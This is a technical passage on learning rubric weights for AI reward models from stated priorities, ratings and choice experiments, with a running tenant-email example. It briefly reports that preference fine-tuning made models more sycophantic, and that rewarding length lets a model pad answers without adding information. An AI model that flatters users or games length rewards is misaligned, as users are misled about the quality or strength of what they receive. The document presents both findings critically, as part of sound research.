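In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers completed a survey about their reading, including how important they found 12 qualities such as rich characters and original style. Each reader then picked one text from each of 100 pairs of short literary texts. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other 10 with 75.8% accuracy. The best method that inferred a reader's taste from the survey reached about 63%.

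The gap probably overstates the advantage of watching people over asking them. Chung and colleagues trained each reader's model for ten rounds, tested it after every round on the same ten pairs, and kept the best result. If ten people guessed at random on ten pairs, the best score would average about 74%. Successive rounds of one model are much more alike than ten separate guessers, so the real inflation is smaller. But a simple logistic regression, which had no rounds to choose from, predicted only about 62% of choices from a reader's own history. The survey method also kept its best round, but it was tested on more than a thousand pairs, where luck matters far less.

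Chung and colleagues suggest that their survey may have missed what drives readers' choices, that 60 people may be too few to learn from, or that stated preferences may contain contradictory information. The texts may also have been too short for the survey's questions, because a reader who values rich characters learns little about them from 150 words.

### From a general pattern to one person

The participants in PRISM differed in what they rewarded. To compare them, Chen, Zheng and Zhu divided each person's ratings by how much those ratings varied within conversations. On this scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of people have a weight between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% prefer shorter answers. The evidence for these stable differences comes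 mainly from one statistical model. A method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm them for length.

Estimating a particular person's weights is much harder. Chen, Zheng and Zhu randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately in each. The correlation between the two estimates averaged 0.02 across the twelve features. Such a low correlation is consistent with stable differences between people, because participants typically had only six conversations. In simulations where people differed as much as estimated, the correlation for length was only 0.044. By the standard formula for the reliability of longer tests, each person would need around 65 conversations for real differences to account for half of the variation in estimated weights on length.

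The table shows what personal information added to predictions for conversations the model had not seen. The baseline was a single linear model for everyone, with pairwise agreement of 65.8%.

| Change to the model | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, using text features | −0.23 |
| Add stated priorities, using models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Add weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
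| Add the person's requests about length and formatting | +0.13 |
| Use a better model for everyone, with no personal information | +1.11 |

The gain of 0.13 points, the largest from any personal information, is about one more correct pair in 770. The better general model used decision trees, which can capture combinations of features, and was trained on pairs of responses instead of individual ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026), which returned to some of the same participants, also found only marginal gains from training on an individual's ratings.

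So although stated priorities are detectably related to ratings, they did not help predict which answer someone would prefer. A developer with six ratings from each user would do better to improve the general model. This finding is less relevant to the tenant's email, because what the tenant knows about the landlord applies to that particular request and would not show up in six conversations about other things.

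### Which weight should a developer train on?

Suppose tenants say a correct clause matters most, but they give longer emails higher ratings. Training on their stated priorities will then produce a different model from training on their ratings.

An advantage of the ratings is that people gave them while looking at an answer. Ratings also cover things no survey asked about, such as refusals, and show how much each one counts, which the sliders don't. The preference for length could also be genuine, since far more participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones.

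The case for relying on stated priorities is strongest when people can't easily check what they are rating, as with the lease clause. Among the 21 models in PRISM, longer answers may have been more informative. But once a developer rewards length, a model can add words without adding information, and the tenant gets a longer email with the same wrong clause. Accuracy still matters to the tenant, as they said, even if they couldn't act on that when they rated the email.

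PRISM's ratings are also a poor source of weights for the tenant because of the people and models involved. The crowdworkers never had to use the answers, and about 60% of their conversations were about personal values or controversial topics. A length limit cut off about 13% of the responses mid-sentence. Someone with no heating, reading a complete email from a current model, may care much more about the clause and much less about a few extra words.

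A rubric makes the choice easier because it can separate two things that ratings mix together: how much the tenant values a correct clause and how much they like emails that seem correct. If a judge checks the clause against the lease, the developer needs to know the first. Ratings don't measure it, because nobody told the participants which answers were right, and a slider doesn't show how much of one requirement a tenant would trade for another. Choices between drafts with citations marked as right or wrong would be better evidence. Ratings are more useful for length and tone, which tenants can judge for themselves, provided the drafts are equally accurate.

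## Do weights learned from choices predict preferences better?

In the closest test so far, weights learned from people's choices predicted preferences two to six points better than equal weights, depending on how much data each task had. But the choices did not come from a planned experiment, and the people who made them had not written the requests.

### Fitting weights to 69 writing tasks

*EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,861 requests for text that an online retailer needs, such as product descriptions, delivery messages and replies to customers. The requests cover 69 tasks in 13 categories. Each task has about 15 criteria on average, drawn from a shared list of 37 "abilities" such as keeping to a character limit, making only claims the input supports, and showing empathy. Three language models score each response from 0 to 10 on most abilities, and a program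 checks the rest.

Retail practitioners compared pairs of responses. The main analysis uses the 18,780 pairs on which the annotators unanimously preferred one response, or about 270 per task. For each pair $p$, let $\Delta_p$ be the preferred response's scores minus the other's, scaled so that all abilities vary by similar amounts. The weights $w$ for a task are the non-negative numbers that minimize

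$$\sum_p \max(0,\;1-w\cdot\Delta_p)^2+\mu\,\lVert w-w_{\text{category}}\rVert^2$$

The sum on the left is a margin loss. A pair adds nothing to it if the preferred response leads by at least 1, and otherwise adds the square of the shortfall. Suppose the tenant picks Response 1, the cold draft with the right clause, over Response 2. With weights of 1.8 for the clause, 0.4 for length and 0.6 for friendliness, Response 1 leads by 0.8, so the pair adds 0.04. With a weight of 1 for each, Response 1 trails by 1 and the pair adds 4. The pairs that the weights predict worst therefore influence the fit most. Unlike the logit model, this method doesn't give the probability that someone will pick a particular draft.

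The term on the right pulls the task's weights towards those of its category, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the pull. In the simplest case, where every pair differs by one unit on a single ability, the pull has the same effect as adding $\mu$ pairs in favor of the category's weight. The category weights are fitted to all the pairs in the category, with an optional pull of the same kind towards global weights fitted to every task.

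The pulls that worked best were weak, at 0.03 on the task weights and zero on the category weights. Even a weak pull determines an ability's weight when a task's responses never differ on that ability, because nothing counteracts it. In 81 of the 1,069 combinations of task and ability, no pair of responses differed by more than half a point.

The table gives pairwise agreement, in percent, on requests not used to fit the weights. For the last column, Liang and colleagues left out all of a task's preference data and used weights from other tasks.

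| Scoring rule | Unanimous pairs | Pairs with a majority | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judges | 78.5 | 69.2 | – |
| Equal weights | 82.5 | 72.7 | 82.6 |
| Global weights | 85.2 | 75.1 | 84.6 |
| Category weights | 87.1 | 76.3 | 84.8 |
| Task weights | 89.0 | 77.3 | – |

Task weights beat equal weights by 6.4 points on the unanimous pairs and by 4.6 points on the larger set of 39,321 pairs with a majority. The unanimous pairs are probably easier, since every rule did 9 to 12 points worse on the larger set. On new tasks, global weights beat equal weights by about 2 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0), and category weights did not do significantly better than global ones. The lead of category weights on familiar tasks may come mostly from having pairs from those same tasks in the data.

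Liang and colleagues chose the strength of the two pulls using the same held-out pairs on which they report agreement, which makes the result for task weights look slightly too good. The effect is probably small, because with the category's pull at zero, every strength they tried for the task's pull gave at least 86.8% agreement, 4 points above equal weights. The global weights don't depend on this choice, and they gain 2.6 points over equal weights. Counting tied scores as errors may also favor learned weights a little, because equal weights tend to produce more ties.

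A bigger limitation is that retail practitioners made the choices. They know what a good product description looks like, and a retailer may want exactly their standards, but they can't know what one tenant wants from one landlord.

### Importance, or a correction for the judge

Learned weights can predict preferences better without measuring importance. The clearest evidence is a test by Fan and colleagues that defines the better response as the one that meets more criteria, so every criterion matters equally. Equal weights would make no mistakes in this test if the judge were perfect. Yet weights from a small network trained on correct rankings did better than equal weights in nine of ten combinations of judge and scoring method.

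The largest gain was with yes-or-no marks, from 56.8% to 62.0% of response groups ranked entirely correctly. The other gains were between 0.4 and 2.1 points. There were no differences in importance to learn, so the network can only have learned which marks to trust and how to break ties. The benchmark's own importance weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten combinations.

Something similar probably happens in the retail data. When Liang and colleagues used one judge instead of the average of three, the gain from global weights rose from 2.6 points to between 3.5 and 4.6. The practitioners' priorities were the same in both cases, so the extra gain must come from handling noisier marks or more frequent ties. A developer who changes the judge should refit the weights, even if users' priorities stay the same.

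Equal weights predict people's preferences very well when those same people give the marks. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), Japanese listeners compared pairs of recordings on five qualities, such as emotion and timing, and chose the better one overall. An equally weighted sum of the listeners' own verdicts on the five qualities predicted their overall choice with 93.0% accuracy, leaving little room for better weights to improve the prediction. However, the listeners' overall impression may have influenced their separate verdicts. Also, 55% of those verdicts were ties, so there may have been few trade-offs in which the weights mattered.

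Good predictions don't guarantee well-measured weights either. Liang and colleagues resampled the requests 300 times and refitted the weights each time. For food delivery recommendations, format had 42% of the weight, with an interval of 33% to 51%. For user reviews, style and language had 63%, but the interval ran from 0% to 73%. This is the flat maximum that Dawes described, in which very different weights can predict almost equally well.

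### The criteria contribute more than the formula

Researchers were fitting rubrics to human judgments before rubric rewards became common. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), whose method dates from 2024, had a language model answer nine questions about conversations with IT-help chatbots. A small neural network, trained on 741 ratings from 24 annotators, then used the answers to predict each annotator's rating of overall satisfaction, from 1 to 4.

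On 223 real conversations, rated by the annotators who held them, the network's typical error was 0.42, compared with 0.90 for the language model's estimate of satisfaction. Without the parameters specific to each annotator, the network's error was 0.60. These gains may be overstated. On the synthetic conversations used for training, the method's error was half that of always guessing the average rating, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings. If both figures cover the same ratings, a correlation of 0.40 means the error could fall by about 8% at most, not by half.

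The main obstacle was the model's answers. When the network also received the annotator's own answers to the other eight questions, the correlation on real conversations rose from 0.35 to 0.72.

Liang and colleagues tested this method and three other fitted ones on their retail pairs. LLM-Rubric reached 86.3%. The other three, each with its own criteria or metrics, reached between 74.1% and 82.4%, so none beat equal weights on the 37 abilities. When all the methods used the scores for those abilities, nearly every way of combining them reached 86% to 87%, so most of the gap between the methods came from what they measured.

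Two other projects also suggest that the criteria matter most. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 36,600 preference pairs to build a shared bank of criteria, fit a weight for each, and train a selector that picks six criteria to suit the prompt. On a benchmark of hard pairs, the same judge was right 82.8% of the time with this system and 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself. With criteria that people had written for each request, accuracy was 83.1%. The system changes both the criteria and the weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights.

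In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 70 preference pairs to learn the wording of the criteria, without fitting numerical weights. An 8-billion-parameter model that judged with these criteria scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs.

A model can also learn from human choices to set the weights itself. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a new rubric at every turn of a conversation with someone who needs emotional support. Each rubric divides its weight between understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. The training data included 2,800 pairs of responses, and a majority of three annotators had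 picked the better response in each pair. The model received a reward when its rubric scored the preferred response higher, and a smaller reward when the order of its weights matched the kinds of support that response gave.

After this training, the rubric favored the preferred response in 59.4% of 166 new pairs, up from 47.6% before. The improvement came from breaking ties, since the share of wrong rankings stayed at about 29%. Removing the reward for ordering the weights lowered the share of correct rankings to 56.4%, a difference of only five pairs.

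Before learning from preferences, the model gave the most weight to understanding throughout the conversation, but afterwards it gave the most weight to feelings until about the eighth turn. The choices evidently contained information about priorities that the model had not learned from its earlier examples, which a language model had written.

### How fitted weights differ from a choice experiment

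None of these projects ran a choice experiment in the economists' sense, where researchers plan how the options differ. Hashemi and colleagues fitted a model to ratings, and the others used choices between responses with unplanned differences. *PReMISE* (2026) uses similar statistics to a choice experiment, fitting a logistic regression to differences in marks on 1,000 comparisons and testing it on 250 others, but those comparisons also come from an existing dataset.

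When no one plans how the drafts differ, some requirements hardly vary between them. The models in the retail benchmark averaged 9.83 out of 10 on protecting private information, so few pairs could show how much practitioners care about it. An experimenter would include some drafts that leak a customer's address and would know which ones do, whereas fitted weights depend on a judge noticing the leaks.

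These gaps may do little harm for ranking ordinary responses, but they become serious if training makes a rare failure common. In the landlord example, nearly every draft asks for the repair, so weights fitted to ordinary drafts could be close to zero for that requirement, even though it is the only one the email can't do without.

### Five hundred choices for one set of weights

Market researchers often size choice experiments with a rule of thumb from Bryan Orme, a specialist in conjoint analysis. If $n$ people each make $t$ choices between $a$ options, and no attribute has more than $c$ levels, the experiment should satisfy

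$$\frac{n\,t\,a}{c}\geq 500$$

This means each level appears about 500 times. With two drafts per choice and two levels per requirement, the landlord email needs 500 choices. If each tenant made 12, the experiment would need 42 tenants, who would read about 120,000 words between them.

The rule gives a sensible number here. If all the tenants have the first tenant's coefficients, and their 500 choices are spread evenly over the four pairs in the earlier design, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.19. The clause outweighs length and friendliness combined by 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.27, so the experiment would very likely detect the difference. With only 12 choices from one tenant, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.8, which is far too large to detect it.

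A conjoint study of one product usually takes hundreds of respondents, thousands of dollars and several weeks, according to *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025). Running a 500-choice experiment for each of the 130,000 requests that Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists for would take 65 million choices.

Running a separate study for each request would be wasteful even if a developer could afford it. To find out which of the two drafts tenants prefer, the developer could collect about 30 choices between them without estimating any weights. Developers estimate weights so that they can reuse them on drafts and requests that nobody has judged.

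### Sharing weights between requests

A developer could instead run choice experiments on types of request, such as letters that assert a legal right, and types of requirement, such as correct citations, length limits and tone. Twenty types of request would need about 10,000 choices, roughly a quarter of the number of majority pairs in the retail data. The developer could then adjust the shared weights with a little evidence from the user.

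Liang and colleagues tested a version of this by discarding most of their training data, keeping only a few pairs per task. The table shows the resulting agreement, in percent. "Own pairs only" means that the task's weights were not pulled towards any others. Equal weights, which need no pairs, reached 82.5%.

| Pairs per task | Global weights | Own pairs only | Own pairs with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
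| 11 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| 21 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 85.4 |
| 52 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 86.6 |
| 105 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 87.3 |

With 11 pairs per task, fitting each task separately is worse than not fitting weights at all. Sharing across tasks fixes this, but most of the benefit comes from the global weights, and the task's own 11 pairs add only about half a point. With so few pairs, the best pull on the task weights was 3, a hundred times stronger than with all the data.

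Separate weights began to predict preferences better than equal weights somewhere between 21 and 52 pairs. Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per predictor would require more than 200 pairs for a task with 15 abilities. The separate weights probably needed fewer because they could not be negative and because Liang and colleagues had removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed.

Choosing the types is harder. Category weights barely improved on global ones for new tasks, so grouping requests by business function captured little of what makes priorities differ. For the landlord email, it might work better to separate tenants who expect a dispute from those who don't, even though both would type the same request.

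A single choice can help to tell whether a tenant is in a dispute or on good terms with the landlord. Suppose experiments have shown that the first tenant's coefficients apply in disputes, and that when relations are good the coefficients are 2.0 for the repair request, 0.4 for the clause, 0.6 for length and 1.0 for friendliness. If both situations are equally likely, the average weight on the clause is 0.28, less than the 0.33 for length and friendliness combined, so Response 2 scores higher. A tenant in a dispute would pick Response 1 with a probability of 0.69, and one on good terms with a probability of 0.23. If the tenant picks Response 1, the probability of a dispute rises from 50% to 75%. The average weight on the clause becomes 0.36, against 0.29 for length and friendliness combined, so the draft with the right clause scores higher in the next comparison of this kind.

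Asking the tenant directly would be faster, if the developer knows to ask about a dispute. In PRISM, a person's other ratings did not improve predictions for that person, but participants rated whatever the models wrote, on a different topic each time. A choice designed to distinguish two known types of user should be much more informative.

There is little evidence yet from real users. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tests learning from choices pooled across users, but a program simulates those choices. Its two authors made 204 choices each to check the simulation, so even the human data did not come from the kinds of students it was meant to represent.

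### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared equal, judge-assigned, stated and choice-based weights on the same requests, with the people who made those requests judging the responses. Existing studies cover parts of this:

- Shen and colleagues compared equal and judge-assigned weights on votes by people who had written the prompts.
- *CriterAlign* (2026) compared the same two kinds of weights on preferences between pieces of code, where equal weights reached 47.5% and judge-assigned weights 49.6%. A related method that compared the two responses side by side on each criterion reached 61.8%.
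- Liang and colleagues compared equal weights with weights learned from choices, but other people had written the requests.
- PRISM has stated priorities and ratings from the same people, but the priorities concern AI models in general.

The full comparison would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could recruit people who have a real email to send and ask each person to weight the requirements, using questions that describe specific failures. A language model would assign its own weights from the request alone. Each person would then make a dozen planned choices between drafts, and the researchers would pool these choices by type of request to learn a third set of weights. To test all three sets, each person would judge new pairs of drafts, with a note on whether each draft's facts were right. The researchers would count how often each set of weights predicted the person's choice.

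If two sets of weights rank 15% of pairs differently, a study needs about 2,900 new pairs to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in their agreement with people's choices. Three hundred people could judge ten pairs each, but the study would need somewhat more judgments because one person's choices tend to be similar. Each participant would read about 5,300 words, including the planned choices. The new pairs should include ordinary drafts from current models as well as planned ones, because testing only planned trade-offs would exaggerate how often the weights matter.

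## What follows when users weight requirements differently?

Pooling choices from many tenants makes the estimated weights more precise but combines tenants who want different things. Suppose 70% of tenants have the first tenant's coefficients, while the other 30% care little about the clause and want a short email above all, perhaps because their landlords read messages on a phone.

| | A: repair | B: clause | C: length | D: friendly | Utility of Response 1 | Utility of Response 2 |
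|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (70%) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Second group (30%) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Average | 1.20 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 2.52 | 2.68 |

The first group prefers Response 1 by 0.8, and the second prefers Response 2 by 2.4. The averaged coefficients favor Response 2 by 0.16, so a developer who used them as weights would train the model to write the email that seven in ten tenants like less.

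That may be reasonable, because the second group's preference is three times as strong. But a developer who looks only at the average won't know that the groups disagreed. Economists call such differences preference heterogeneity, and they have three standard ways of modeling it.

### Three models of people who differ

The mixed logit model treats each person's coefficients as a random draw from a population. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, write each coefficient as a population average plus a personal deviation, which typically follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The analyst estimates the average and the spread. The probability of all the choices that tenant $n$ made is then the logit probability, averaged over the coefficients the tenant might have:

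$$P_n=\int \prod_t \sigma(\beta\cdot d_{nt})\,f(\beta)\,d\beta$$

Here $f$ is the distribution of coefficients, and $d_{nt}$ describes the tenant's $t$-th choice. It has a 1 for each requirement that only the chosen draft meets, a −1 for each that only the rejected draft meets, and a 0 for the rest.

The shape of $f$ is an assumption, and a bad one can give the wrong answer. If the analyst assumed a normal distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations as the two groups, they would estimate that about 4% of tenants prefer a wrong clause and 10% prefer an email over the word limit. They would also estimate that only 46% prefer Response 1, when the true figure is 70%, and so get the majority preference wrong.

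A log-normal distribution rules out negative coefficients but still has only one peak. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by McFadden and Kenneth Train that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. But this requires a flexible enough distribution, and those are harder to estimate.

Latent class models instead assume a small number of types, with identical coefficients within each type:

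$$P_n=\sum_c \pi_c \prod_t \sigma(\beta_c\cdot d_{nt})$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of people in class $c$. This fits the example exactly because everyone in it belongs to one of two types. Real tenants don't fall into exact types, and the analyst has to decide how many classes to use.

Each choice a tenant makes also updates the probability that they belong to a given group, as in the earlier example of a dispute. If a tenant picks Response 2, the probability that they belong to the second group rises from 30% to 56%. If they make the same choice in another pair with the same trade-off, it rises to 79%.

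The third method, hierarchical Bayes, estimates coefficients for each person while using everyone else's choices to fill the gaps. It usually starts from the same normal distribution as mixed logit, with average $\bar\beta$ and covariance $\Omega$, and updates it with the person's own choices:

$$p(\beta_n\mid \text{choices}_n)\;\propto\;\prod_t \sigma(\beta_n\cdot d_{nt})\;N(\beta_n;\bar\beta,\Omega)$$

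The analyst estimates $\bar\beta$ and $\Omega$ from all the tenants together. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), this pooling lets analysts recover individual preferences from experiments too short to estimate them separately for each person, and Bayesian methods of this kind dominate practice.

For a single coefficient, and if the errors are roughly normal, the result is a weighted average of the person's own estimate $b_n$ and the population's:

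$$\hat\beta_n = w\,b_n+(1-w)\,\bar\beta,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_n^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread of the coefficient between people and $s_n$ is the standard error of the person's own estimate. For the clause, $\tau$ is 0.73, and 12 choices give a standard error of about 1.2, so $w$ is 0.27. Suppose the choices of a tenant in the second group give an estimate of 0.2, which is correct. The model moves the estimate most of the way to the average of 1.32, to about 1.0. With 60 choices, it would move it to about 0.6.

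The pull makes the estimates more accurate on average, since most estimates based on 12 choices would otherwise be far off. But it distorts estimates for the minority more, because the average lies closer to the majority. The estimate for a tenant in the first group, with a true coefficient of 1.8, is 1.45, which is 0.35 too low. The estimate for the tenant in the second group is 0.8 too high.

These models can only use the population's distribution for someone who has not made any choices yet. Salvadé and Hillel therefore use machine learning to predict coefficients from a person's characteristics $s_n$, replacing each fixed $\beta_j$ with a function $g_j(s_n)$. They use social and demographic characteristics, mainly to predict how people travel, but the same function could use a tenant's answer about whether they expect a dispute.

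### The average effect and the majority

Political scientists mostly skip these models and report average effects. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, developed the approach with two experiments. In one, 311 people each chose between six pairs of invented presidential candidates, who differed in eight attributes such as religion, profession and military service. Their measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes:

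$$\text{AMCE}_j=E\big[Y_i(x_j=1,\,x_{-j},\,x')-Y_i(x_j=0,\,x_{-j},\,x')\big]$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ picks the option and 0 otherwise, $x_{-j}$ is the option's other attributes, and $x'$ is the competing option. The average runs over people, the option's other attributes and competing options. The clause's 32-point effect on the first tenant's choices was an AMCE.

With the two groups pooled and all 16 possible drafts equally likely, the AMCE is 23 percentage points for the clause, 14 for length and 11 for friendliness. The figures for length and friendliness add up to slightly more than the figure for the clause, so a developer who used these numbers as weights would again favor Response 2.

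Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) argue in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that researchers often read an AMCE as the majority's preference, even though the majority may prefer the opposite. The AMCE combines the direction of each person's preference with its intensity, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

This can't happen with the four requirements, because both groups want all of them. It could happen if the experiment also varied whether the email copies in the local council. Suppose the first group mildly likes this, with a coefficient of 0.4, while the second group fears antagonizing the landlord and has a coefficient of −1.6. Copying in the council then raises a draft's chances by 7 points in the first group and lowers them by 25 in the second. The AMCE is about −3 points, although 70% of tenants favor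 copying in the council.

Abramson and colleagues also give a method for bounding the share of people who prefer a feature. In the simple case of a yes-or-no attribute that the experimenter randomizes evenly, one person's effect can't exceed 50 points, because half of the competing drafts have the same feature. An average effect of 10 points therefore guarantees only that at least 20% of people prefer the feature, and it takes more than 25 points to guarantee a majority. The clause's effect of 23 points is too small to guarantee one, even though every tenant wants the clause to be right.

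Defenders of the AMCE accept the mathematics but argue that the AMCE measures something different and often more useful. In an election that resembles the experiment, it is the attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, whatever the pattern of voters' preferences. They also argue that the measure should reflect how strong preferences are, because real options differ in many ways at once. If almost every tenant preferred "Dear" to "Hello" but didn't let the greeting decide between two emails, the AMCE would be close to zero, which seems right for a greeting. Finally, they note that the share of people who prefer a feature is very hard to estimate, because each person in a typical experiment makes too few choices to show which way they lean on every attribute.

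I think the defenders are right about elections, where voters must share a single winner. A developer doesn't face that constraint, because two tenants can receive different emails.

 

The AMCE has another drawback as a source of weights. A rubric needs exchange rates between requirements, or marginal rates of substitution, and *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that differences between AMCEs are not such rates. For example, doubling the first group's coefficient for the clause would not double its effect from 32 points to 64, because one person's effect can't exceed 50 points. Weights should come from utility coefficients instead.

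### What a pooled reward model learns

Developers who train reward models on many people's choices face the same problem, usually without noticing. A reward model gives each response a single score, regardless of who made each choice. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell called such missing information "hidden context" and proved that a model trained this way implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

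In the landlord example, the first group picks Response 1 over Response 2 69% of the time and the second group 8%, so Response 1 wins 51% of all choices between the two. Against a draft drawn at random from all 16, however, Response 1 wins 60% of the time and Response 2 wins 62%. A reward model trained on all the drafts would therefore rank Response 2 higher. If the data came from the same tenants but contained only these two responses, the model would rank Response 1 higher.

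The developer also cannot always detect the disagreement afterwards, because a 51% share could come from two opposed groups or from tenants who were all nearly indifferent.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for the correlated probit model, in which people's utilities for different responses follow a joint normal distribution. The correlations matter because they show what liking one response implies about liking another. A developer can identify these correlations by asking people to choose the best of three responses, but not from choices between pairs, however many they collect.

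Suppose two formal drafts and one friendly draft have the same average utility. Users then split 50–50 between any two of them, however their tastes for the drafts are correlated. If tastes for the three drafts are unrelated and equally varied, users choose each one a third of the time when offered all three. But if everyone who likes one formal draft likes the other, users choose the friendly draft about half the time, and the formal drafts share the rest.

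The proof concerns only the overall shares in each pair. If the developer knows which choices came from the same tenant, they can also learn the correlation from pairs, by checking whether tenants who pick one formal draft over the friendly one also pick the other formal draft over it. But many datasets don't record which choices came from the same person. *PRISM-X* lists Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena among those without stable user identifiers or much information about users.

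*MixDPO* brings mixed logit into training. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In DPO, the probability that people prefer one response is $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$. Here $\Delta r$ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of that response than of the other. The fixed number $\beta$, which is not a utility coefficient here, sets how sharply people distinguish between responses. Imai and colleagues let it vary:

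$$P(1\text{ over }2)=E_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big]$$

They tried two distributions for $\beta$, log-normal and gamma, and learned their parameters during training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Data and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
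|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

Imai and colleagues expected little change on the Anthropic data, where preferences seem more uniform and the learned spread of $\beta$ shrank quickly. The log-normal version did change little, but the gamma version lost 11 and 17 points, so something besides the spread of preferences must be affecting the results.

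The method would not help the tenants in any case, because the two groups disagree about which response is better. Both distributions allow only positive values of $\beta$, so everyone in the model prefers the same response and differs only in how consistently they choose it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences but not their direction.

### Bringing the PRISM participants back

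*PRISM-X* tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own ratings. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to talk with four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model fine-tuned on pooled PRISM preferences
- a version fine-tuned on the same preferences that also learned a short numerical code for each user
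- a Llama model whose prompt described the user

The third model resembles hierarchical Bayes. Each user's code is a weighted mix of components that all users share. Part of the training omits the user's identity so that the model also works for new users.

| Model | Chosen after first response | Rating compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 |
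| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Personal fine-tuning beat pooled fine-tuning by only 1.46 points on a 0-to-100 rating scale, and the two did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after a full conversation. Most of the benefit came from training on other people's preferences.

One explanation is that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. Another is that different people ask about different things, and the pooled model had already learned to adapt to the topic. The data were also limited, and short histories reveal little about one person's weights. Under any of these explanations, people could still weight requirements very differently on a particular request, such as an email to a landlord.

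Describing users in the prompt led to lower ratings than not personalizing at all. The average rating was 52 for prompts with only demographic details, 59 for prompts with a summary of the user's preferences, and 65 for personal fine-tuning. However, the prompted models wrote the shortest responses, which accounts for much of the drop in ratings, and larger models would probably use the descriptions better.

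Participants' stated priorities were stable. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But it is easy to agree with one's own old statement, and 47% of participants edited theirs when offered the chance, usually only slightly. A wish for personalized guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

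Fine-tuning on preferences also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. Their sycophancy rose by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale scored by a language model. Among responses of equal length, people's ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity. A developer who learns weights from ratings will therefore pick up both preferences, and the preference for sycophancy can harm users. For example, a tenant may enjoy hearing that their case is strong but be worse off if they believe it.

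GPT-4o also played each participant in the study. Even after reading the person's real conversations, it identified their favorite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

### What a developer can do

The simplest option is to use one set of weights for everyone. It needs the least data and no information about individuals, and *PRISM-X* suggests that it loses little in general conversation. The table shows how much utility the tenants lose on average with this option, compared with getting the draft their group prefers.

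| Policy | First group gets | Second group gets | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged coefficients | Response 2 | Response 2 | 0.56 |
| Majority preference | Response 1 | Response 1 | 0.72 |
| Weights by group, no errors | Response 1 | Response 2 | 0 |
| Weights by group, one tenant in five in the wrong group | mostly Response 1 | mostly Response 2 | 0.26 |

Averaging protects a minority with strong preferences better than majority rule does, but only if the minority is large enough. If the second group made up 20% of tenants instead of 30%, the average would favor Response 1, and that group would get the wrong email every time. Training may also serve small groups less well. A model that Imai and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO tended to fit the preferences of underrepresented education groups less closely, and the overall average hid this difference.

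The average also depends on how carefully people choose. If the second group had the same priorities but made noisier choices, so that its coefficients were half as large, the averaged coefficients would favor Response 1 by 0.20. Scaling each group's coefficients to add up to 1 before averaging removes the effect of noise, but it also treats everyone as caring equally about the email as a whole. A tenant with no heating would then count no more than one with a dripping radiator.

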